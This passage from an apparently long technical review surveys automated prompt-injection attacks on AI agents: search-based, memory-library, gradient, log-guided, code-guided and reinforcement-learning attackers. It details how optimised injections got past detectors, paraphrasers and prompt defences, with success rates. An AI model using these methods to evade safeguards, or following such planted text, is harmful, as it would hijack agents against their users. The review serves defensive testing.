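The search stops after a fixed number of rounds. On AgentDojo, Wang, Siu and colleagues ran ten rounds of three new texts each against an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini. AgentDojo's own handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of the scenarios, the collected templates alone in 63%, and the templates plus the search in 71%. On VWA-adv, a set of attacks on agents that browse and shop online, they ran ten rounds of ten texts each against GPT-4o, and the corresponding success rates were 36%, 54% and 70%. The paper also gives a rate of 60% for the same VWA-adv scenarios, apparently for a small selection of the best texts.

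AgentVigil reports nearly double the success rate of the benchmarks' own attacks. On AgentDojo, 25 of the 33 percentage points gained came from templates that people had collected. The search also depends on these templates. When Wang, Siu and colleagues started it from AgentDojo's handwritten attacks instead, it stopped improving after about four rounds.

The paper's claim that the finished texts transfer well is only partly true. With the same model, the five best texts succeeded in 65% of new AgentDojo scenarios, against 34% for the handwritten attacks. A scenario counted as a success if any of the five worked. The texts also did better than the handwritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but they did worse on GPT-4o (19% against 25%), and both did badly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% against 8%).

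The texts also succeeded less often than the handwritten attacks when the agent repeated the user's request after each tool call (12% against 21%). However, Wang, Siu and colleagues reused texts that they had developed against the undefended agent. A new search with this defence switched on might have found more effective texts, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues did against a similar defence.

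### AutoDojo

AgentVigil fills in the user's task before each attempt, but an outsider who plants text in a hotel review usually doesn't know what the next user will ask for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for a single text that works for many requests. Each search covers one attacker goal and one place to plant the text. The software tries each candidate on every user task that leads the agent to read that place, and scores it by the number of tasks in which the agent carries out the goal.

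AutoDojo starts with AgentDojo's fixed template and the output of two earlier attack methods, and ranks these attacks by score. In each round, an optimiser model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) reads the five best texts with their scores. It diagnoses why some worked better than others and what kind of defence might be active, then writes one new text. This is usually a leading text with one element changed, a combination of two, or a version that blends in better with the surrounding document. If nothing has worked, the optimiser tries a different style, and if recent changes have brought no improvement, it has to change strategy. After six rounds, the search returns its best new text.

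The optimiser is given the attacker's goal and the document around the planted text, but not the agent's replies, its tool calls or the defence. This is stricter than TAP for agents and closer to what an outsider could observe. For example, someone who diverts payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive.

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test defences, and several did much worse against it than against the fixed attack. PIGuard, a classifier that removes sentences that look like planted instructions, blocked the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini in every scenario, but AutoDojo's texts succeeded in 28.0% of them. Against DataFilter, a language model that cleans up what the tools return, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. One text that got past PIGuard looked like an ordinary invoice and contained no sentence that read as a command.

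CaMeL, a defence that checks where the arguments of each tool call came from, kept the success rate of both attacks on GPT-4o-mini at zero. But with CaMeL the agent solved only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, against 66.7% without a defence.

AutoDojo also beat PIGuard more often when the user's request left the choice of action to the content the agent read, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. It succeeded in 54.2% of these scenarios, compared with 17.3% when the request spelled out the action and its details. The 54.2% figure comes from only four user tasks and 24 scenarios, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

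AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed template. Against GPT-4o-mini without a defence, it succeeded in 52.4% of the scenarios and the template in 58.6%. The gap was wider against Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 34.7% for AutoDojo and 50.4% for the template. Ma and colleagues explain that the search must return a new text even if one of its starting texts was better, and that its subtler texts can be less effective as commands. A real attacker could use the starting text instead, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide to risk.

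Longer searches help a little. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, success was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Success fell to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues gave the optimiser more detailed feedback, which included why each text had failed and PIGuard's internal scores. They think the optimiser concentrated on passing the filter and wrote texts that no longer steered the agent. They tested this on only one model and defence, but the result is a reason to doubt that more information always helps the attacker. AUTOPI gives its attacker model a diagnosis of every failure, on the assumption that this information helps.

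The method has trouble when successes are too rare to rank the candidates. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's workspace suite because, in 52.9% of its scenarios, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Their AgentDojo results cover the remaining 389 pairs and exclude the suite that makes up most of the current benchmark. They repeated the study on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, where success rates mostly rose again, but by less. Success against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, for instance, rose from 6.6% to 14.8%.

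They ran each test only once because of cost, and say they do not present small differences as findings. Yet they say success against DRIFT, another defence, more than doubled on every model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, or from about one scenario to six.

Ma and colleagues also compared AutoDojo with four other adaptive attacks, including AgentVigil, and allowed each the same number of agent runs. Against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the best of the four succeeded in 23.1% of the scenarios. The fixed template did far better against the same agent, which suggests that the four attacks had too few runs to work properly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that those methods normally use more runs.

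### PIMiner

TAP starts from scratch for each new scenario and AutoDojo for each new goal, but PIMiner keeps what it learns. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner as a system of cooperating agents, all running on Claude models in the main experiments. Its memory is a library of attack strategies stored as text files. Each file describes one strategy, with a general template, examples, the models and tasks it suits, and the conditions in which it fails.

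For each scenario, a router agent reads short summaries of the strategies and chooses up to three. An attacker agent writes an injection, analyses the failure if it doesn't work, and tries again, up to ten times. The attacker also receives a digest of what worked in earlier scenarios against the same target. After each batch of scenarios, a digester agent uses the results to update the strategy library. After a success, it can add an example to a strategy, widen the range of tasks listed for it, or create a new file if the idea is new. After repeated failures, it narrows the range, so the library can improve even after a batch with no successes.

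PIMiner is a black-box attacker only after training. While it builds the library, the attacker agent sees every step the target takes, which makes this phase grey-box. Wang, Yin and colleagues consider this realistic because many agents' software is public and an attacker could build a copy to practise on. In the test phase, the attacker sees only the target's final output and whether the attack worked, though it still knows the user's task and the name of the target model.

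Wang, Yin and colleagues trained PIMiner on 20 scenarios from AgentDojo and 20 from the IPI Arena, against four models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then tested it on 30 other AgentDojo scenarios and the remaining 21 from the IPI Arena, with up to ten attempts per scenario.

| Target | In training? | AgentDojo (30 scenarios) | IPI Arena (21 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
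| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The first two rows show that the strategies can work on models that PIMiner had never attacked. Against Claude Opus 4.5, PIMiner succeeded in one scenario on each benchmark. With so few scenarios, each success changes the success rate by three to five percentage points. The test scenarios come from the same two benchmarks as the training scenarios, so the table gives little evidence of how the library would do in an unfamiliar setting.

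The best evidence that the memory helps comes from an experiment in which Wang, Yin and colleagues removed it. They compared the full system with an attacker that remembered only the current scenario, using four targets not used in training. The full system's average success rate was about 20 points higher with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and about 18 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The library also helped other attackers. Adding it to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks against GPT-4o-mini, raised the number of successful IPI Arena scenarios from 3 (14%) to 11 (52%).

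Two of the paper's other comparisons are weaker. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark, PIMiner succeeded in every scenario against GPT-5-nano, while TAP succeeded in 8% and PAIR in 1%. But the figures for TAP and PAIR come from an earlier paper. PIMiner ran on 30 scenarios, used Claude Opus 4.7 as its attacker, and had already trained against GPT-5-nano. The attacker model and the training may explain as much of the difference as the search method does.

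Wang, Yin and colleagues also compare PIMiner's first-attempt success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (28.6%) with the roughly 1% that human contestants achieved in the IPI Arena. The human figure averages all attempts, including early experiments by people still learning what worked, whereas PIMiner had already practised on that model with other scenarios from the same contest.

The only limitation they discuss at any length is their reliance on Claude models, which they chose to save money. Damianakis and Psounis point out another limitation, that two of the seven strategies supply about 80% of the library's examples. Such a library may break many scenarios while testing only a few kinds of attack.

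### What a search costs

The number of texts a method tries is a poor measure of its cost, because the methods spend their effort in different places.

| Method | New texts tried | Who writes them | Does the attacker know the user's task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP for agents, tailored version | Up to about 100 per scenario | GPT-5 | Yes |
| AgentVigil | 30 on AgentDojo, 100 on VWA-adv, each on many scenarios | GPT-4o-mini | Yes, through a slot in the template |
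| AutoDojo | 6 per goal and place, each on all relevant user tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| PIMiner, after training | Up to 10 per scenario | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes |

The figure for TAP follows from its settings and applies to a search that never succeeds, which tries 9 texts in the first round and 24 in each of the next four. The search may also run the same text several times, because an agent does not always react the same way. Hofer and colleagues report that a search takes an average of about 0.6 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

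PIMiner's ten attempts are few by comparison, but they follow a training phase of up to 1,600 attempts (160 combinations of scenario and model, with ten tries at each). Wang, Yin and colleagues put the cost of querying the targets in that phase at about $20, excluding the three attacking agents, which they assume the user runs on an existing Claude subscription. In every attempt, the attacker model also reads up to three strategy files and the history of the scenario. The router's main purpose is to reduce this reading. It cut the attacker's input by 43% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little or no loss of success.

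## White-box and grey-box testing, and what inside access adds

A black-box attacker has to run the target to find out whether a change to an injection helps. A tester with the model's weights can use gradients to estimate the effect of thousands of changes without trying each one, and a tester with the agent's logs or program code can see how far a failed attempt got. Both kinds of access should make attacks stronger, but in tests on agents so far, logs and code have helped more clearly than gradients.

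### How a gradient attack works

The best-known white-box attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which researchers developed in 2023 to jailbreak chatbots. It surrounds the attacker's goal with extra tokens and keeps changing them until the model becomes likely to produce a chosen output. The finished text usually looks like gibberish. Hofer and colleagues, who adapted GCG to agents, write its objective as

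best *x* = arg max P( *y* | *C*(*f*, *x*) ).

Here *x* stands for the tokens the attacker controls, and *f* for everything else the agent reads, such as its instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions. *C* inserts *x* into an email or document, *y* is the output the attacker wants, and P is the probability the model assigns to *y*. The software uses the loss, −log P, which falls from 4.6 to 0.7 as the probability rises from 1% to 50%.

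Each search by Hofer and colleagues has four steps:

1. The software places 15 adjustable tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for each position, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss.
3. It builds 256 candidate texts from the promising swaps, runs them through the model and measures the actual loss of each.
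4. It keeps the best candidate and returns to step 2, for 800 rounds in all.

A full search therefore tries about 205,000 candidates. The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a much larger one. The software also discards any candidate whose text would split into different tokens when the agent reads it, because an attacker can plant only text, not the tokens themselves.

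Agents make this harder. Against a chatbot, *y* can be a short, agreeable opening such as "Sure, I can help", because the model tends to continue from there. An agent has to name the right function and fill in the right arguments. Using the whole function call as *y* is difficult because P is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If every token had a probability of 80%, a ten-token target would have a probability of about 11%, and a forty-token target about 0.01%.

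Hofer and colleagues therefore chose as *y* a plain sentence in which the agent announces that it will carry out the attacker's goal. In a small test, this succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% when *y* was the exact function call. But an agent can announce an action and then get it wrong, so the search optimises a proxy for the attacker's goal.

The objective also covers only the agent's next output. When the agent calls a tool, the result adds text that the attacker may not have foreseen, and no gradient passes through the tool. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in attacks that first fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. Optimised strings helped with the first step, which they were optimised for, but not with the second. Against an agent running Vicuna-7B,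 a small open-weight model, the plain attack without any defence completed the first step 62% of the time and, when it did, completed the second 81% of the time. With optimised strings, averaged over a set of defences, the figures were 90% and 75%.

### GCG and TAP on the same agents

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, the black-box tree search, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, made by pairing five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of the four suites. The targets were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5. GCG can't run on GPT-5, whose weights are secret, so they reused strings optimised on the open models. They didn't run TAP on Gemma3-4B because they found no way to serve that model with tool calls.

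Both methods had a single-task and a universal variant. Universal GCG minimised the average loss over the same 18 training pairs that universal TAP used. The table shows average attack success rates. GPT-5 wrote the attacks for TAP.

| Target | GCG, single-task | GCG, universal | TAP, single-task | TAP, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Below 1% (reused strings) | Below 1% (reused strings) | 4.5% | 4.7% |

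TAP was also faster. A single-task search took about 1.5 hours with GCG and 0.6 with TAP. A universal search took 21.9 hours with GCG and 2.4 with TAP, because GCG has to work through all 18 training pairs repeatedly.

Success rates differed widely between suites, which the averages don't show. On Slack, single-task TAP succeeded about 67% of the time against Qwen3-4B. On workspace, universal GCG did at least as well as TAP. Even stating the attacker's goal as a plain instruction worked about 25% of the time on Slack and 20% on banking, but almost never on workspace or travel.

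Hofer and colleagues conclude that black-box search substantially outperforms gradient-based search, but much of TAP's lead depends on the model that writes its attacks. With the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP succeeded less than half as often as universal GCG against Qwen3-4B, although single-task TAP stayed ahead. The results therefore reflect what a strong attacker model knows about persuasion, as well as the difference in access.

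To test transfer, Hofer and colleagues optimised GCG strings on Qwen3-4B and then tried them unchanged on seven other models.

| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

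The strings kept a good part of their effect on much larger models from the same family but lost nearly all of it on models from other families. These rates are higher than an average string would achieve, because Hofer and colleagues used only 20 scenarios in which GCG had already succeeded on the source model. All the strings were also optimised on a single source model, and using several at once might make them transfer better.

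The experiment covers only GCG's strings. Hofer and colleagues did not try TAP's readable injections from Qwen3-4B on GPT-5, but they did look at what worked on each model. Qwen3-4B often followed injections that simply claimed authority. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims, and the injections that succeeded against it looked like normal document content or presented the attacker's goal as something the user's task required.

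### A robust target or a weak optimiser?

A low success rate for GCG could mean that the target resists attack or that the search is poor. For Qwen3-4B, poor search is clearly part of the reason, since TAP succeeded about twice as often on the same scenarios.

Hofer and colleagues also ran GCG with random token swaps instead of gradient-guided ones, keeping the rest of the method the same. On the Slack and workspace suites, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the normal version about 25%. The random version also broke more of the scenarios at least once (67% against 50%), so the gradients gave no visible benefit. But the random version still used the model's probabilities to calculate each candidate's loss and pick the best one, so the experiment does not show that a tester gains nothing from inside access.

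Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's weakness to the loss varying so much from one text to the next that the locally best swap often doesn't lead to a successful attack. They also note that in Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve defences, gradient attacks were the least effective automated method on AgentDojo.

The result below 1% for GPT-5 is even weaker evidence of the target's resistance, because it measures how well strings transfer from small models, and nobody in the study optimised a string against GPT-5 itself. Nobody without GPT-5's weights knows how well it would resist a gradient attack. A developer who reports that GCG failed therefore has weak evidence of safety unless a readable-text search such as TAP failed too.

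### White-box attacks on eight defences

Zhan and colleagues used GCG and related methods to find out whether defences survive an attacker who knows everything about them. Their attacker had the weights of the agent's model and of any detector, along with the exact prompts. They tested eight defences:

- a trained classifier that flags injections, a language model asked to do the same, and a filter for improbable text;
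- a warning in the agent's instructions, delimiters around tool output, a repeat of the user's request, and a paraphrase of outside content;
- a version of the agent's model with extra training on injections it had resisted.

They ran 100 scenarios from the InjecAgent benchmark against agents based on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent, and most defences lowered these rates. With strings optimised against each defence, the success rate rose above 50% in every case. (Two of the eight defences did not suit the Llama agent, so it faced six.)

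The attacks worked because Zhan and colleagues gave the search a different objective for each defence. Against a detector, the software minimised two losses together:

joint loss = α × attack loss + (1 − α) × detection loss.

The detection loss falls as the detector becomes more likely to call the text harmless. Zhan and colleagues set α to 0.5. The trained classifier flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

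The filter for improbable text caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings. Zhan and colleagues therefore switched to AutoDAN, a variant that builds more fluent text from left to right, and the filter caught 1% of those strings. To get past the paraphraser, they optimised extra tokens that made it reproduce the attack string in its output. This step raised the success rate against the paraphrased Llama agent from 8% to 54%.

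GCG did better here than in the comparison with TAP, but Zhan and colleagues gave it an easier job. Their scenarios begin when the agent has just read the planted text, and a direct attack counts as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool. The search only had to make the agent likely to produce a short opening that named this tool. AgentDojo runs the whole task and checks that the action happened with the right details. Its contexts are also longer, averaging about 3,800 tokens in the cases Zhan and colleagues used, compared with 1,000 in InjecAgent.

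Zhan and colleagues also tested the Llama agent on 16 AgentDojo scenarios. Optimised strings succeeded in nine scenarios without a defence, in seven when the agent's instructions contained a warning, and in five when a language model screened the tool output. Plain injections succeeded in one, one and none, respectively. The gain from optimisation was still large, but the attacks did worse than on InjecAgent, mainly, they think, because AgentDojo's contexts are longer.

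Nine of 16 is 56%, well above the 23% that Hofer and colleagues got from single-task GCG on undefended Qwen3-4B. The models differ, and 16 scenarios are too few to give a precise rate. Hofer and colleagues also averaged over four searches per scenario and six trials of each result, so a failed search lowered their figure even when another search on the same scenario had succeeded.

The two studies also had different aims. Zhan and colleagues showed that a white-box attack can break these defences on small models, even with an inefficient method. They did not run a black-box attack for comparison, so their results do not show that access to the weights was necessary. AutoDojo later got injections past several defences without the weights. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, so a combination might hold up better, and they did not measure how the defences affected ordinary work.

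### VeriGrey: tool calls as coverage

Most companies that build agents pay to use another company's model. They can't access its weights, but they can log what the agent does. VeriGrey uses these logs the way a coverage-guided fuzzer uses code coverage. The fuzzer records which program branches each input reaches and keeps any input that reaches a new one, even if the input hasn't caused a failure.

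Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, explain that branches are a poor guide to an agent's behaviour, because the agent may run the same code to read a file as to overwrite one. VeriGrey tracks the sequence of tool calls instead. It tests one user task at a time, as follows:

1. The tester adds a small wrapper to the agent's tools, which logs every call.
2. VeriGrey puts each attacker goal into a fixed template, runs the agent on each resulting injection and stores the tool sequences.
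3. It selects a stored injection and decides how many rewrites to make. The injection earns one rewrite if it triggered a new tool, one if it triggered a new transition between two tools, and one if the whole sequence was new.
4. A language model writes the new versions. It receives the attacker's goal, the user's task, the failed text and the tool calls that followed. Its instructions are to present the goal as a necessary step in the user's task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging.
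5. VeriGrey runs each new version. It records a success as a finding and keeps a failure for further rewriting only if the tool sequence was new.
6. It returns to step 3 until it has reached every goal or used up 100 runs.

Suppose all earlier attempts made a coding agent read a file, edit it and run a security scan. If a new injection makes the agent fetch a web page after the scan, that produces a new tool, a new transition and a new sequence, so VeriGrey gives the injection three rewrites. If the agent only repeats the old sequence, VeriGrey drops the injection. A black-box fuzzer would treat both attempts as equal failures.

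Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a black-box fuzzer on all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. The table shows the average share of attacker goals that each method reached at least once. Each user task had 8.7 goals on average, so the limit of 100 runs allowed about 11 per goal. In each row, one model both ran the agent and wrote the attacks.

| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
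| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

Zhang and colleagues wrote the black-box fuzzer themselves, as a simpler program inspired by AgentVigil, whose code was not public. Their version rewrites every seed once, without AgentVigil's method of choosing promising seeds, and its instructions do not require a link to the user's task. A better black-box attacker might have narrowed the gap.

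VeriGrey's ablation gives a fairer estimate of what the logs add. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey reached 59.6% of the goals without feedback from tool calls and 44.0% without context bridging, which links the attacker's goal to the user's task. An attacker can make that link without inside access, given a good guess at the task. So the logs account for about 11 of the 33 points by which VeriGrey beat the black-box fuzzer, and most of the rest comes from better instructions to the model that writes the attacks.

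The logs helped most with the goals that AgentDojo's designers rate as hard, many of which take several steps. VeriGrey's success rate on these goals was 43.3% with feedback from the logs and 21.6% without it. This fits the design, because VeriGrey keeps injections that lead the agent into new and often longer sequences of actions.

VeriGrey also did better than the black-box fuzzer against defences, which Zhang and colleagues tested on 31 user tasks with GPT-4.1. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each tool call, cut the black-box fuzzer's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's fell only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Nasr and colleagues got past the same defence with the same kind of injection. Restricting the agent to tools it had selected in advance worked much better, holding VeriGrey to 17.4%.

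### VeriGrey on real agents

Zhang and colleagues then attacked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, through a security-scanning tool they controlled. They set ten goals, such as stealing a secret file or altering system settings, and gave each method 50 runs for every five goals. VeriGrey achieved nine goals and the black-box fuzzer six. In one case, the log showed that Gemini CLI had twice tried to follow the injection and failed only because its commands did not work. Each failure involved a new command, and a later attempt succeeded.

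The difference of three goals is less certain than it looks. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the agent's tools, the black-box fuzzer reached a goal it had missed without the restriction. A defence should not make an attack easier, so chance probably played a part. The researchers also let Gemini CLI act without asking for approval, which a careful user would not do.

Their other case study used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can download new skills from a public registry. Zhang and colleagues chose ten malicious skills from the registry that security scanners had flagged. Only one of the ten made OpenClaw do harm in its original form. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with up to 20 runs per skill, all ten worked when OpenClaw ran on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. This shows that resisting the known version of an attack gives an agent little protection. Zhang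 and colleagues ran no black-box search on the same skills, so it is unclear how much the logs contributed.

### AgentFuzz: from the prompt to dangerous code

AgentFuzz uses the agent's program code as well as its behaviour. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, designed it to find places where text from a user's prompt can reach a dangerous operation, such as a function that executes code or queries a database. Security researchers call these taint-style vulnerabilities. The attacker is a user of the agent, often over the web, and the flaw lies in the software around the model. (AgentFuzz has no connection with AgentFuzzer, the name under which Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) first published AgentVigil.)

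One real agent had a document search tool with a permission check. If the search text contained a certain keyword, the tool passed part of that text to a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. To exploit this, a prompt has to make the model choose that tool from several similar ones and then pass it text that meets the condition.

AgentFuzz looks for such prompts in five steps:

1. It scans the code for dangerous calls and traces backwards to find which functions lead to each.
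2. A language model reads the names of these functions, infers what the tool is for and writes an ordinary request that should activate it.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent, records which functions run and scores the attempt.
4. It rewrites the request with the best score. If the model chose the wrong tool, a language model changes the wording. If a condition in the code blocked the way, a constraint solver works out a value that satisfies it, and AgentFuzz puts that value into the matching part of the request.
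5. Once a request reaches the dangerous call, AgentFuzz adds a harmless test command and checks whether it arrives there.

The score for each request is

*F* = 0.5 × *S* + 0.5 / *x* − (0.2 × *a* + 0.1 × *b*).

*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the purpose of the vulnerable tool. The distance *x* is how far the run was from the dangerous call in the program's control flow. The counts *a* and *b* are how often AgentFuzz has already selected this request and others for the same chain of functions, and they help it avoid repeatedly selecting the same ones.

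With these weights, the rating can contribute as many as 5 points, while distance normally contributes no more than 0.5. Distance is also often unknown, because Python agents tend to choose the next function while running. Liu and colleagues found 34 flaws with the full score, 27 when they dropped the rating and relied on distance, and 26 when they selected requests at random. Distance, the measure that guides ordinary fuzzers, therefore added almost nothing here, and nearly all the benefit came from the rating's comparison of meanings.

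Liu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents, with GPT-4o running both the agents and AgentFuzz. The agents' code contained 828 dangerous calls, and AgentFuzz spent five minutes testing each one. It reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, including AutoGPT, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were real and exploitable. The abstract gives the number of CVE identifiers (entries in the public register of software flaws) as 23, but a later passage gives 27. The whole test took 69 hours of processor time, and model fees were at most about $7 per agent.

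These results are stronger evidence of practical value than a benchmark score because the flaws were in software that people use. The claim that AgentFuzz finds 97% of such flaws is weaker, since it comes from a list of 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. Liu and colleagues also checked a random 83 of the roughly 790 calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws in those calls, and the share it found would be closer to 77%. One vulnerable call is too few for a firm estimate, but it suggests that the true figure is below 97%.

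LLMSmith, an earlier tool that only reads the code, found 10 of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz raised none because it runs the agent and reports a flaw only after its test command has reached the dangerous call. LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws, but this was partly because its list of dangerous functions was short. Sixteen of the 25 involved functions that were not on the list, so a longer one would have helped.

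Fourteen of the 34 flaws became exploitable only after Liu and colleagues added text to get past the model's refusals. Some developers had relied on telling the model to reject risky requests, where a check in the code would have been more reliable. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) applies a similar method to requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. Its tool, AgentDoS, found 36 new flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and 15 of those flaws have CVE identifiers so far.

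### Which access suits which tester

Testers seldom need inside access to show that someone can hijack an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks on agents succeed with black-box access. Logs, code and weights are more useful for finding the cause of a failure and judging how far to trust a test that finds no failures.

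A customer with only the interface can test whether particular attacks work on the finished product with all its defences in place, which is often what a buyer needs to know. But when an attack fails, the customer can't tell whether the model ignored the injection, a filter removed it, or the agent tried to follow it and made a mistake. The customer may also miss a successful attack if the interface shows only the agent's reply. Attack strings developed on an open-weight model will rarely help unless the product runs on a model from the same family, so the customer should ask the supplier which model it uses.

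An auditor with logs can separate these kinds of failure. When Hofer and colleagues planted payment details in a bill, GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and asked for confirmation, but still included the details in its plan. If nobody is there to reply, a test may count this as a failed attack, although in real use a busy person might approve the payment. The log also shows which tools the tests never triggered, and so which harms they could not have revealed, but not whether a different injection would have triggered those tools.

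An auditor who also has the code can look for flaws like those AgentFuzz found and point to the line that needs a check. This matters because a better model does not fix such a line. The lab that trains the model may never see the code, which often belongs to the company that built the agent.

A developer with the weights can test a defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works, as Zhan and colleagues did. The developer can also measure how probable a harmful action is before it happens, and compare that probability before and after safety training. A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists, although a real attacker without the weights might not find it. If the attack fails, the developer still needs to run a black-box search on the same scenarios, because GCG searches so badly that its failure proves little.

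## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

TAP, AutoDojo and PIMiner use a ready-made language model to write their attacks. They record information from failed attempts in a prompt or a library of text files, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model's weights. The attacker tries many injections, and each round of training makes the successful ones more probable. After training, it can write an injection for a new scenario without a search.

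OpenAI has worked on training attackers with reinforcement learning since at least 2024. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), OpenAI used a language model to write attack goals and criteria for judging success, then trained an attacker on them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's red teaming for a browser agent as driven by reinforcement learning.

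### The training loop

Most of these attackers train with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which developers also use to train models on mathematics. As Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, describe it, each round has four steps:

1. The software picks a scenario, which consists of a user's request, the content the agent will read and the attacker's goal.
2. The attacker model writes a group of *K* different injections for that scenario.
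3. The target runs once with each injection. The reward *r* is 1 if the attack reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software compares each reward with the group's average and updates the attacker's weights.

The comparison gives each injection a score called its advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).

The mean and standard deviation are those of the *K* rewards in the group, and ε again prevents division by zero. The update makes injections with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To do this, it maximises the group's average of

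min( *ρ* × *A*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *c*, 1 + *c*) × *A* ).

Here *ρ* is the probability of the injection under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and "clip" keeps that ratio within the stated limits. If *c* is 0.2, raising a successful injection's probability by more than 20% in one update doesn't increase the objective any further, which limits how much a few lucky results can change the attacker. Standard GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model.

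The loop needs only the outcome of each run, so it works on a target whose weights are secret.

### Why a robust target gives no signal

The following table shows the advantages for groups of eight injections, ignoring ε.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | None to score | 0 |

With one success in eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or 2.65. If none or all of the eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

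Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each injection succeeds with probability *s*, the probability of an informative group is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ.

With groups of eight, the chance that a group is informative is 57% when *s* is 10%, about 8% when *s* is 1%, and 0.08% when *s* is 0.01%. One pass through 310 training scenarios would produce about 177 informative groups when *s* is 10%. When *s* is 0.01%, it would take about four passes to produce one.

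A target that fails once in 10,000 attempts is still a risk if an attacker can send a million emails, but a reinforcement learning attacker will struggle to train against it because successes are too rare to provide much reward. When a trained attacker scores zero, the target may be secure, or the attacker may never have learned anything.

### Making use of rare successes

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with plain GRPO in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Their attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, but its success rate stayed near zero against models with defences. Training on Llama first and then switching to GPT-4o didn't help, because by then the attacker had specialised in beating Llama. Partway through the Llama training, however, it occasionally found strategies that also worked on a more robust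 model.

RL-Hammer trains against an easy target and a robust target at the same time. An injection earns a reward of 1 if it beats both, α if it beats only the robust target, 1 − α if it beats only the easy one, and 0 otherwise. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses RL-Hammer to test a defence, weights the two targets 3 to 1, so beating only the robust target earns 0.75 and beating only the easy one earns 0.25.

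RL-Hammer also drops the penalty for drifting from the original model, which slowed the attacker down. It gives a reward only if the attacker encloses its injection in set markers, because without this rule the attacker sometimes wrote endless text.

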